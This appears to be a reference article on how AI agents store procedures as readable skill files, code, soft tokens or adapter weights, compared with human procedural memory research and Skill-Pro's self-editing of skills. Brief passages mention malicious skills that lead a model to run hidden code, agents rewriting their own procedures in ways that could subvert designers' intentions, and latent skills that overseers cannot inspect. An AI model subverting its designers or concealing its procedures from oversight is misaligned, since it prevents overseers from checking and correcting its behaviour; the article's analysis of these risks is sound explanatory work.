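# Explicit and Implicit Procedural Memory in AI Agents: Readable, Hidden, Compiled and Latent Skills

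## What is a skill in an AI agent, and where can it be stored?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding a document, filling in a form or repairing faulty software. A skill is a reusable procedure for a recurring kind of task, and a skill library is the collection of stored skills from which the agent selects. Developers mostly write skills as text, which a person can inspect and edit. The largest public platform in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) holds more than 700,000 such skills. Several research groups now propose moving skills out of text and into program code, or into numbers that the model processes directly, mainly to save computation. An overseer, meaning a person or program that reviews an agent's skills or conduct for its operator, its users or the public, can check a written procedure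 before the agent runs it but cannot read a table of numbers in the same way.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between procedural and declarative memory in people. Procedural memory is memory for how to do something, such as riding a bicycle. Most people would struggle to describe each movement, which is why researchers call much of it implicit. Declarative memory is memory for facts and events, such as the date of a battle or what happened at yesterday's meeting, and a person can usually put it into words. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, class an agent's skills as procedural memory because skills hold how to act, while other stores hold facts and past events. Unlike a person's procedural memory, an agent's is often a written document.

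### The model and the software around it

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

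Before a model can compute with a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. It looks up the embedding in a table with one entry for each token in its vocabulary, so a prompt of a hundred tokens becomes a sequence of a hundred embeddings. All later computation works on these lists of numbers, and it would also work on lists that don't match any token.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once. Instructions, conversation and documents all have to fit inside it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes models as stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from one call to the next. Anything an agent needs to remember must therefore be stored in the weights or supplied from outside at each call.

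The surrounding software, or harness, turns a model into an agent. It assembles the text, calls the model and scans the output for tool calls, which are short passages in an agreed format that name a program and its inputs. The harness runs the program, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. Zhou and colleagues describe this loop as observation, reasoning, action and a new observation. A tool is a single operation, such as a web search. A skill adds the missing guidance on when to search, what to do if the search fails and how to check the result.

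Without skills, an agent works out its method afresh each time. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of error a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers' two older remedies. Putting every procedure into the standing instructions at the head of the prompt uses more tokens with each addition. Procedures trained into the weights go out of date, because an organisation's software and conventions change faster than anyone retrains a model.

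### How a skill file works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its skill format on 16 October 2025 and released it as an open standard on 18 December, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. *LatentSkill* (2026), a paper on moving skills into weights, lists Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI among the harnesses that have adopted the format.

Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation describes a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold reference documents, templates and scripts.

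For example, a firm might need a sales report each month from a new spreadsheet. The procedure is to leave out refunds, total the sales by region, compare each total with the previous month's and point out any change of more than 10 per cent. The firm's monthly-report folder contains a SKILL.md file, a report template and a short script that does the sums. When the agent starts, the harness puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the prompt. This takes about 100 tokens per skill, so fifty skills would take about 5,000.

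An employee then uploads October's spreadsheet and asks for the report. The request matches the description, so the model issues a command to open SKILL.md. The instructions, normally under 5,000 tokens, enter the context window only at that point, and they refer to the template and the script. The model opens the template, which adds its text to the context, and issues a command to run the script. Only the script's output, not its code, enters the context.

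The model chooses a skill mainly by its description, so Anthropic tells skill writers to state both what the skill does and when to use it. Unlike a standing instruction, a skill is loaded only when needed. Badhe and colleagues count as a skill a procedure that the harness inserts only when a particular kind of programming job comes up, but not a general instruction to format every answer in a certain way.

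Anthropic's *Skills overview* lists skills from Anthropic, partner companies such as Notion and Figma, organisations' administrators and individual users. *What are skills*, the introduction to the open Agent Skills standard, says the format makes skills easy to audit because anyone can open SKILL.md and understand what the skill does. That is fair for the instructions, but a skill's folder may also hold scripts. In that case Anthropic advises reviewing every file, because a malicious skill can lead the model to run code that does not match the skill's stated purpose.

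### Voyager and CoALA

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early skill library for an agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 wrote a small program for each task, such as making a stone shovel. The harness ran the program in the game, returned any errors for revision and asked a second instance of GPT-4 whether the task was complete. Programs that passed went into the library. The system computed a single embedding for each program's full description, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. For a new task, it fetched the five closest matches.

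The library helped most with harder goals. With or without it, the agent made wooden and stone tools after about the same number of rounds of prompting, but only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. Wang and colleagues then emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks. Successful runs took 18 to 21 rounds on average with the library and 26 to 36 without, though these figures are rough because there were only three runs per task. AutoGPT, a different agent, completed none of the four tasks unaided but completed three of them at least once with Voyager's library, which is better evidence that the stored programs were useful in themselves. Later systems, such as Skill-Pro, build up written instructions from an agent's own runs.

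In the same year Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a general vocabulary for such designs. They took it from older AI programs that modelled human thought, notably Soar. Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, episodic memory holds past experience, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds the means of acting. They divided procedural memory into implicit knowledge in the model's weights and explicit knowledge in the agent's code, which includes prompt templates as well as programs. They judged it significantly riskier to let an agent write to its procedural memory than to its other stores, because a new procedure can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

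*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes CoALA as the standard reference on agent memory, but criticizes it for applying the same updating and forgetting rules to facts and experiences. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) argues that procedural memory has had the least explicit treatment of CoALA's kinds of memory, and that it remains largely in weights or scattered across prompt templates, skill libraries and scripts. The division into code and weights is also too coarse for current work, because it has no obvious place for numbers that are stored outside the weights and that nobody can read.

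### Four places to keep a procedure

The skill of writing the sales report can be stored in four forms. As text, it is a page of instructions that the model works through each time. If October's spreadsheet labels refunds as "returns", the model can probably tell that the rule for refunds still applies. But working through the instructions uses tokens every time, and the model may skip a line.

A compiled skill is one that developers have turned wholly or partly into code that runs without the model interpreting each step. In this form, the report is a program that produces the same totals from the same spreadsheet every time and uses almost no tokens. If a column is renamed, however, the program may stop or, worse, include refunds in the totals without anyone noticing. A programmer can still read the code and find the fault. Skills often combine text and code, as in the firm's folder. Zhou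 and colleagues call such skills hybrid and consider them the hardest to coordinate, because the documents and scripts have to stay consistent.

The third place is the model's input, after tokens have been converted to embeddings. A soft token is a learned list of numbers, the same length as an embedding, that the harness inserts among the prompt's embeddings. It need not match any word in the vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) showed that a series of soft tokens can adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. *SoftSkill* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agent skills. On one question-answering test, replacing a written skill of 2,035 tokens with 32 soft tokens raised the model's accuracy, although the text did better on some other tasks. In the firm's case, the prompt would contain 32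 lists of numbers, the employee's request and the spreadsheet, but no sentence about refunds.

The procedure can also go into the weights. An adapter is a small, removable set of changes to a model's weights, and the usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A model's weights form large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W untouched and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

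W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength of the change. When r is small, B and A together hold far fewer numbers than a full matrix. For example, a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, whereas B and A hold 98,304 when r is 4. Hu and colleagues used this method to reduce the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

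*LatentSkill* describes a system that produces such an adapter from the text of a skill. The harness would mount the monthly-report adapter, let the agent write the report and then remove the adapter. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly. Developers can also train a model until it performs a skill without being given the skill's text. This is called internalisation, and it may change the whole model, leaving no separate part to remove. According to *LatentSkill*, skills fused in this way become difficult to update, remove or combine.

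Soft tokens and skills in weights are both latent skills, meaning that they consist of numbers, with no text for the model to read. The source skill of a latent or compiled skill is the readable text it was made from. *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents* (2026) contrasts ordinary text compression, which aims to preserve meaning, with skill compression, which has to preserve the text's effect on the agent's behaviour. An adapter could therefore reproduce the firm's reports without containing anything that corresponds line by line to the instructions.

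### Form, access and cause

Text, code, soft tokens and weights differ in form. An overseer also needs to know who has permission to see a skill and whether the skill causes the agent's behaviour. These are separate questions, although people easily confuse them. The sales report shows that a readable skill may not be available for everyone concerned to check, and that a skill they can check may not describe what the agent does.

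If the firm sells its reports to clients, it can keep SKILL.md as plain text on its own server and send them only the finished report. This is system-level concealment, where end users can't read a skill but the system, and possibly its operator, still can. The firm could also publish its adapter for anyone to download, but nobody would find the refund rule by inspecting it. Access can also be partial. Anthropic lets users of its Claude app see skills appear in the model's displayed reasoning as it works, but this reveals less than the full contents of a skill's folder.

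*LatentSkill* presents lower exposure as an advantage of storing skills in adapter weights, since readable skills in a prompt can reveal proprietary procedures. But converting a skill to weights hides it from everyone who has only the adapter, including the firm's own auditors, unless the firm also keeps the source skill and shows it to them.

A skill's source text may be readable by everyone and still have no influence on the agent. Tao and colleagues note that the original text can stay on file for editing, search and record-keeping while only the soft tokens reach the model. If a manager at the firm edited that text to include refunds, the next report would still exclude them until someone retrained the soft tokens. Similarly, SKILL.md may say that the totals exclude refunds while the script includes them, and a reviewer who reads only SKILL.md will approve the skill. Even text that enters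 the context window may not affect the output. The model may overlook the line about refunds, or it might have excluded refunds without that line, because its training contained many reports that did so.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stored skill causes the agent's behaviour. The direct test is to change the skill, for example by deleting the line about refunds from the text or setting the adapter's α to zero, then run the agent again on the same spreadsheet and compare the reports. Reading the skill cannot establish faithfulness. One comparison is rarely enough, because a model's output can vary from run to run. Broader tests show that written skills can affect performance. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered them by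 1.3 points. The firm cannot tell from such averages whether its own refund rule affected October's report.

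## How does human procedural memory compare with a skill library?

The best-known evidence that people store skills separately from facts comes from patients with amnesia. Cohen and Squire (1980) taught eight such patients to read mirror-reversed words. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. Four patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows alcoholism. Three had amnesia from electroconvulsive therapy and one from a brain injury. The patients and six healthy people read aloud from cards with three reversed nouns each, on three consecutive days and again 13 weeks later. Half the cards recurred throughout the experiment, while the others appeared only once.

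Both groups became faster on the new cards as well as the recurring ones. Memory for particular words can't explain faster reading of new words, so the patients must have learned the skill of mirror reading. They learned it at about the same rate as the healthy group and still had it after 13 weeks, although they were poor at recognising the words they had read. The patients benefited less from the recurring cards than the healthy group did, probably because part of that benefit came from remembering the words.

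In a 1984 experiment by Martone and colleagues, which Oudman and colleagues also review, eight Korsakoff patients learned mirror reading at a normal rate but did not recognise the words. Ten people with Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia deep in the brain, recognised the words but did not learn mirror reading at a normal rate. These opposite results make it unlikely that mirror reading is simply an easier test than recognising words, which even a damaged memory can pass.

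These groups were small, and Korsakoff patients do worse than healthy people on some other procedural tasks, such as mazes. But the basic result holds for movement too. In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993), patients learned as well as healthy people to trace a pattern seen in a mirror, and they could apply the skill to a second pattern. One patient, H.M., who had developed amnesia after brain surgery for epilepsy, still had the skill a year later.

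Researchers at first took such findings to show two kinds of memory, one open to conscious recollection and one not. *Memory systems of the brain* (Squire, 2004) describes how they came to distinguish more systems, which depend on different brain structures, including the hippocampus, amygdala, neostriatum and cerebellum. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (Squire and Dede, 2015) divides long-term memory into declarative memory and several nondeclarative forms. These include skills and habits, simple conditioning, and priming, in which a recent encounter with something makes it easier to recognise. Procedural memory is therefore only part of what psychologists call implicit memory, and a skill library has no obvious counterpart to the rest.

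### Anderson's account of practice

Amnesia shows that factual memory can be impaired while skill memory still works, but it doesn't explain how a healthy learner turns facts into skills. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) proposed a mechanism and built it into ACT, a computer model of human thought and the forerunner of the better-known ACT-R. In ACT, declarative memory is a network of facts. Procedural memory consists of productions, which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A production applies when its condition matches the contents of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once.

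According to Anderson, people who receive instructions first learn only facts about the skill. They act on those facts with general procedures they already have, such as trying each item on a list until one works. He watched three high-school students who had just read a textbook page on geometry proofs. The page listed four kinds of reason that can justify a line of a proof (givens, definitions, postulates and theorems) but gave no steps for finding the right one. The students still had some success with the first exercise, and one said aloud that he was trying the givens first. Anderson compares the instructions to a computer program that an interpreter, itself a program, reads and carries out.

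Interpretation is flexible but slow, because the learner has to recall each fact and hold it in mind while taking many small steps. Practice removes both costs through two processes, which Anderson illustrates with dialling a telephone number. The beginner has two general productions:

- If the goal is to dial a number, and this is its first digit, dial the digit.
- If a digit has just gone in, and another follows it in the number, dial the next digit.

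These work for any number, as long as the person keeps the number in mind. The first process, composition, merges productions that apply one after the other into a single production. If the goal is to dial a number, and one digit comes first and another second, the merged production dials both. This saves a step, but the person must still remember the digits.

The second process, proceduralization, builds the remembered facts into the production. Suppose the number is Mary's, 432-2815. Proceduralization replaces the general terms "first digit" and "second digit" with 4 and 3, and removes the conditions that looked up those digits. The resulting production is "If the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3." With more practice, the two processes create a single production that dials all seven digits as soon as the person decides to call Mary.

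Anderson gives the expected number of productions after n rounds of composition as Naⁿ, where N is the number at the start and a is the fraction that remains after each round. If every neighbouring pair merges, a is one half, and three rounds reduce seven steps to about one. Merging is limited because the merged production's condition must fit in working memory.

The finished production is fast and frees attention, but it can dial only Mary's number. The production doesn't erase the original fact, but someone who stops using that fact may forget it. Anderson notes that people sometimes can recover a familiar number only by dialling it.

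He called the whole change knowledge compilation. The term describes human learning and shouldn't be confused with a compiled skill, which is program code. His direct evidence included a student learning the side-angle-side rule for congruent triangles. On the first problem, the student reread the rule, matched it to the diagram piece by piece and repeatedly lost track. After four more problems, the student recognised almost at once that the rule applied and no longer recited it. One student's remarks can't establish the mechanism, but a later experiment supports it. In *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997), people practised rules that worked in both directions. Over four or five days, they became quicker in the direction they had practised. A stored fact should serve both directions equally well, so practice had probably built something more specific.

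### How much of a skill can people put into words?

Some skills don't seem to fit Anderson's claim that knowledge of a new domain always starts in declarative form. In the serial reaction time task, an asterisk appears in one of four places on a screen and the participant presses the key below it. Unknown to the participant, the places follow a repeating sequence. Oudman and colleagues write that people respond faster to the sequence than to random positions, without reporting that anything repeats. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, traces the term "implicit learning" to A. S. Reber's experiments in the late 1960s, in which participants studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They could later judge better than chance whether new strings obeyed the rules, but they struggled to state them.

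Other skills are first learned in words but remain after the words are forgotten. Oudman and colleagues describe a Korsakoff patient who learned a method for squaring two-digit numbers over seven sessions. He applied it as well as the healthy participants did but could not state it when asked or handle exceptions to it. In *The Facilitation of Cognitive Procedures*, participants sorted examples into categories with the labels in view. They later judged new examples from those categories faster and more accurately, even when they could no longer recall the label.

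*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people often misreport the causes of what they do. In one older experiment, by Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then thought of making a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen another hint, which Maier had found helped no one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

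In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their choices from general beliefs about what usually causes them, rather than observing the causes directly. On this view, people explain a choice correctly when its real cause happens to be one they find plausible.

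Nisbett and Wilson (1977) acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants'. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy mixed because it was heavily cited but no experimental programme continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the usual reading of the stockings study. It argues that shoppers who miss the effect of position have failed to identify a cause of their decision, not failed to observe the decision itself.

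More recent experiments are more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), people chose between options that differed in several respects, then reported how heavily they had weighed each one. The average correlation between their reports and the weights that best fitted their actual choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half also identified their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. But *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces, were secretly given the other one, and explained why they had preferred it. These results suggest that people report some causes well and invent others, and that we can't tell which they are doing from how fluently they explain themselves.

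All of this evidence concerns judgement and choice. Someone could know exactly why they chose a bicycle and still be unable to say how they balance on it. The dispute over practised movement is more relevant. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reject the common reading of H.M.'s case, that he acquired a skill with no knowledge of it. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the tracing task. In later work by Roy and Park, patients with amnesia used unfamiliar tools more smoothly from day to day, but only if someone explained each day what the tools were for.

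Stanley and Krakauer therefore divide a motor skill into two parts. One is motor acuity, the precision and smoothness of a movement, which improves with practice and may not require knowledge of facts. The other is knowing which movement to make and when. A tennis player who had to be told each morning what a backhand is would not count as skilled. On this analysis, H.M. gained acuity but never acquired a full skill.

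In a supportive reply, *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, Toner (2014) points to professional golfers, who work out the effect of the wind before a shot and deliberately rebuild their technique throughout their careers. In *Knowledge and skill*, van Dijk and Bongers (2013) object that the argument still treats knowledge and skill as separate kinds of thing, with knowledge controlling skill. Najenson and Fresco (2021) take a middle position in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How*, arguing that neither side explains well how knowledge relates to the variability of movement, or what practice contributes to knowledge.

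Even if Stanley and Krakauer are right, the knowledge behind a skill may not be readable, because they count something as knowledge if it guides action, whether or not the person can state it. Their example is a boxer who knows how to fight a left-hander but can explain it only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how". Human skill is not wholly implicit, since people can often say what they are trying to do and why, but they are much less able to describe how they do it.

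### The comparison point by point

The table compares a practised human skill with a readable skill such as the monthly-report folder.

| | Practised human skill | Readable skill file |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Repeated practice, often after instruction | A person or an agent writes it, and it is ready at once |
| Access in words | Partial, and sometimes wrong | Complete for the instructions, but not for how the model follows them |
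| Speed | Increases with use | Does not increase with use alone |
| Attention or context | Needs less attention with practice | Takes up context every time it is loaded |
| Transfer between individuals | Teaching, then fresh practice | Copying |
| Editing | Slow retraining | A change to the text, effective at the next loading |
| Forgetting | Often slow, and rarely deliberate | No decay, but the text can go out of date |

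The two systems differ in speed because they respond differently to use. In Anderson's model, each production has a strength that grows with successful use. The expected time to select a production is inversely proportional to its strength, so one that has become twice as strong takes half as long to select. A skill file doesn't strengthen with use. The model reads the same instructions for the hundredth monthly report as for the first, using roughly the same number of tokens, unless someone has rewritten the file.

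A skill file's clearest advantage over human procedural memory is that it can be copied. A pianist can give a pupil only advice and demonstrations, and the pupil must then practise. A firm can install the same SKILL.md for a thousand agents in an afternoon. According to Jiang and colleagues, smaller models with carefully written skills can even outperform larger models without them. Agents with the same file may still behave differently, because each model interprets the text in its own way.

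Anderson's explanation of why human skills are hard to correct also explains why a file is easy to correct. A fact influences behaviour only through the procedures that use it, so a person who finds it false can mark it as false and ignore it, whereas a production controls behaviour directly. He imagines telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. If the child stored this as a fact, it would soon lead to contradictions and the child would reject it, but if it became a production, it would stop the child from ever trying to achieve anything.

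Athletes can correct ingrained movements, but it takes work. Toner describes drills in which a coach has the athlete alternate between the faulty movement and the right one, so that the athlete notices the difference again. Correcting a skill file can be as simple as deleting a line. That ease is a weakness if the wrong person has permission to edit the file, or if an agent rewrites its own file after a single lucky run.

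Human skills and skill files are lost in different ways. The mirror-reading patients kept their skill for 13 weeks without practice, and people can't drop a bad habit at will. A file doesn't decay with time, and deleting it removes its instructions completely, though not whatever the model had already learned about the task. The greater danger is that a file stays in the library after it has stopped being useful. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that an agent may replay a procedure from one successful run in a situation that it no longer fits.

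### Is a skill file procedural memory?

Jiang and colleagues say that it is, and their formal definition shows why. They write a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, and π is the policy, the instructions or code that determine what to do. T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface, which gives the skill's name, inputs and outputs. For the monthly report, C is a request for the report, π covers the refunds and regional totals, and T is satisfied when the report is complete. C and π match the two halves of a production.

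Human procedural memory and a skill library also do similar work. Jiang and colleagues note that, in ACT-R, experts stand out less for the facts they know than for their stock of procedures, which leave working memory free for harder thinking. A skill file likewise saves the agent from working out a method afresh. Skill-Pro relies on the same analogy. Defenders of the analogy can add that procedures are unspoken in human brains but don't have to be. A pianist's production rules would still be procedural memory if somebody found a way to print them out.

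The opposing argument is that the agent has not learned the procedure, even though the file contains it. A model that reads SKILL.md is like Anderson's geometry students working from a textbook page, because it uses general abilities to interpret the instructions as data. The text also takes up space in the context window, as facts do in working memory. Anderson took the end of verbal rehearsal as a sign that a student had moved beyond this stage, and an agent that reloads the file for every report never reaches that point. SKILL0, a method for training skills into weights, starts from the premise that following a skill is not the same as learning it.

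Roy and Park's amnesic patients needed fresh instructions every day but handled the tools better each time. An agent with fixed weights also needs its instructions again for each task, and the harness supplies them as the experimenter did. Unlike the patients, the agent does not improve with practice unless something writes the experience down. By this test, it has only the part of the skill that the patients lacked, which is explicit knowledge of what to do.

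If the file isn't the agent's procedural memory, the obvious candidate is the model's weights, which Sumers and colleagues class as implicit procedural memory. Weights affect each output directly, without any text to interpret, and the model acquires its abilities through many small adjustments to them. But they match human procedural memory imperfectly. Weights also hold facts, such as the capital of France, so they are a declarative store as well. Unlike a person's skills, they don't change with every attempt. And the model learned much of what it can do by predicting text during training, without first following instructions for the same task.

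Scripts complicate both positions. The script that calculates the firm's totals runs without step-by-step interpretation, like a finished production. But the model still has to read instructions to decide to run it.

Much of this disagreement is about what "procedural memory" means. In this reference it means memory for how to do something, so a skill file qualifies because of what it contains. Under a definition that requires a store to control behaviour without interpretation, a finished production qualifies but the file doesn't. No experiment could decide between the two definitions. Calling a file procedural memory also doesn't give it any of the properties of ACT-R's procedural memory. Ding and colleagues observe that agents have inherited the vocabulary of the older architectures but not their enforced boundaries between kinds of memory, so nothing stops a procedural lesson from overwriting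 a fact.

Other parts of the dispute are factual. A developer can test whether an agent can still do the task without the file and whether it gets faster with repetition. How much of the procedure the file contains is also a factual question.

Two of Anderson's three students misapplied geometrical rules even though their textbook page contained no error. They believed that a rule justified a line of proof whenever its conclusion matched the line, and they never checked whether its conditions held. The page was written for readers who already knew how to apply a rule. SKILL.md also relies on unstated knowledge. It says to point out any change of more than 10 per cent, but not which month's total to divide by. A reviewer could approve every line and miss the mistake, because the model would supply the faulty step itself. Anderson's students needed extra instruction, and the firm could likewise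 add a sentence to the file once somebody had noticed the wrong percentages.

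## How does an agent learn readable skills from experience?

An agent can correct its own skills if it records its runs, works out what went wrong and rewrites the text. A plausible correction may still do harm, so the system also needs to test new text and discard what fails. Skill-Pro, which Mi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is a detailed recent example. The conference website still lists it under its first title, *ProcMEM*. In Skill-Pro, the language model's weights stay fixed, and the agent stores everything it learns as short written skills.

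### The parts of a skill

Each skill in Skill-Pro has an activation condition, a procedure of three to five steps and a termination condition. These match C, π and T in Jiang and colleagues' definition. For example, SelfConsistencyCheck applies when an action must obey known rules or earlier feedback. The agent proposes an action, looks for any rule it would break, revises it and checks again. The skill ends once an action passes.

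The developers show this skill at work in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent has to clean a tomato and put it on a countertop. It walks to the fridge and reads that it is closed. Without the skill, the model tries to take the tomato out anyway, which the simulation doesn't allow. With the skill in its prompt, it opens the fridge first.

Skill-Pro separates the choice of a skill from the choice of an action. In a state s, a selection rule μ picks a skill ω. The model then picks an action a with that skill's text in its prompt. The probability of a particular skill followed by a particular action is

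μ(ω | s) × π(a | s, ω)

where π stands for the language model. If μ picks SelfConsistencyCheck with probability 0.8, and the model then opens the fridge with probability 0.9, the agent takes this route with probability 0.72. A skill can stay active for many steps. A separate prompt has the model decide whether the skill has finished or no longer fits the situation, and if so the agent chooses again.

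This structure helps with learning because different mistakes call for changes to different parts of the skill. The activation condition needs work if the agent used the skill at the wrong moment, the procedure if the steps led to a bad move, and the termination condition if the skill stopped too early or ran too long.

### Corrections drawn from past runs

After a batch of runs, Skill-Pro gives the model the record of each run, its reward and the text of the skill in use, and asks it to find the root cause of the result. The model returns written advice for correcting the skill, with one entry for each part and a blank where a part needs no change. The developers call this advice a semantic gradient, whereas a gradient in ordinary training is a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight.

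Their worked example comes from Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The code had four different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, the player received a black peg for every correct digit in the correct place and a white peg for every correct digit in the wrong place. The agent guessed 1234, received two white pegs and immediately guessed 1234 again, which the game rejected as invalid. Four of its ten submissions repeated an earlier guess. Its last new guess, 3216, received three black pegs. The agent then submitted 3216 twice more, and the game ended with a reward of 0.75.

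The agent already had enough information to win. The guess 1234 had earned no black pegs, so the code's second digit could not be 2, and the 2 had to be the wrong digit in 3216. Only 4 or 5 could replace it. With a 4, the first guess would have earned three white pegs instead of two, so the code was 3516.

The active skill, StrategicPlanning, covered the opening of the game and ended after the first feedback. According to the model's diagnosis, the skill had no working step for tracking past moves. The correction adds a history of guesses to the procedure. Before submitting a guess, the agent must check it against the history and replace any repeat with a nearby alternative that fits the feedback so far. The correction also keeps the skill active until the agent has stored its first guess, the constraints from the feedback and the rule against repeats. The entry for the activation condition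 is blank.

This is a sensible response, but it might not work. The game had already warned the agent three times about repeated guesses, and the developers' standard prompt for Mastermind also forbids them. The correction adds a routine for following a rule that the model had been breaking, and only a test can show whether the routine helps.

A single failure can also be a fluke, so Skill-Pro pools the corrections from the whole batch and instructs the model to act on recurring weaknesses and ignore details peculiar to one run. The model then writes several candidate versions of the skill, or a new skill if the old one doesn't suit the situation.

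### The PPO Gate

Playing new games with every candidate would be slow and expensive, so Skill-Pro tests candidates on the old records. For each recorded action, it calculates how likely the model would have been to choose that action with the candidate's text in the prompt instead of the old skill's. The probability ratio at step t is

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ, ω′) / π(aₜ | sₜ, ω)

where ω is the old skill and ω′ the candidate. A ratio of 1.5 means that the candidate makes the action one and a half times as likely.

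Skill-Pro also needs an estimate of whether the action was a good one. It adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run, usually giving later rewards less weight, and subtracts a running average. The result is the advantage, Aₜ. It is positive if the run went better than usual from that point on. The candidate's score combines the two quantities:

J(ω′) = average of min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

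The average is over the steps of each run and then over the runs. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this formula, known as PPO, for training the weights of neural networks. Clipping stops a training step from changing the network too much based on one batch of data. On seven simulated robot tasks, the method averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, on a scale where 0 was random behaviour and 1 was the best result. Skill-Pro uses the formula only to score text and doesn't change any weights.

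Suppose a record has just two steps and ε is 0.2, so that the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The numbers here are invented.

| | Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | +0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bad action | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The score is (0.24 − 0.08) / 2 = 0.08. The candidate made the good action more likely and the bad action less likely, and clipping limited its credit for both. Harmful changes count in full because the score uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products. For example, if the candidate had raised the probability of the bad action by half, that step would have counted as −0.15 rather than the clipped −0.12.

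Skill-Pro adds the highest-scoring candidate to the library if its score is above zero. According to the developers, a positive score means the candidate should outperform the old skill. But the old skill can have a positive score too. If the text doesn't change, every ratio is 1, and the score in this example is (0.2 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.05. The candidate's estimated improvement over the old skill is therefore 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03.

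A candidate skill that makes the good action less likely and the bad one more likely could still pass. With ratios of 0.9 and 1.1, for example, its score is (0.18 − 0.11) / 2 = 0.035.

An unchanged skill always scores the average advantage of the batch, which is zero only if the batch went exactly as well as the running average. A slightly harmful edit can therefore score above zero after a lucky batch, and the gate can reject real improvements after a poor one. For example, with advantages of +0.1 and −0.2, the unchanged skill scores −0.05, and the highest score that clipping allows a candidate is still only −0.02.

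PPO's original use doesn't have this problem, because training changes the policy to raise the score and never compares the score with zero. Skill-Pro could avoid the problem by requiring a candidate to score higher than the unchanged skill, whose score is simple to calculate from the advantages already available. Choosing the best of several candidates reduces the risk, but all of them may be worse than the original.

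Another limit is that the gate can only score actions that the agent took. The agent never guessed the answer, 3516, in the Mastermind game, so that record gives a candidate skill no credit for leading the agent to it. The advantages are also crude. If the game gave its reward only at the end and the running average was 0.6, every move in that 0.75 game would have an advantage of about +0.15 before discounting, including the repeated guesses. The game would then count in favour of a skill that produced more repeated guesses. Averaging over many games should reduce such errors, though a small batch may not be enough.

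The gate also needs the model's probabilities for each output token, which some commercial providers don't supply. When these probabilities are unavailable, the developers suggest having a language model judge the candidates instead.

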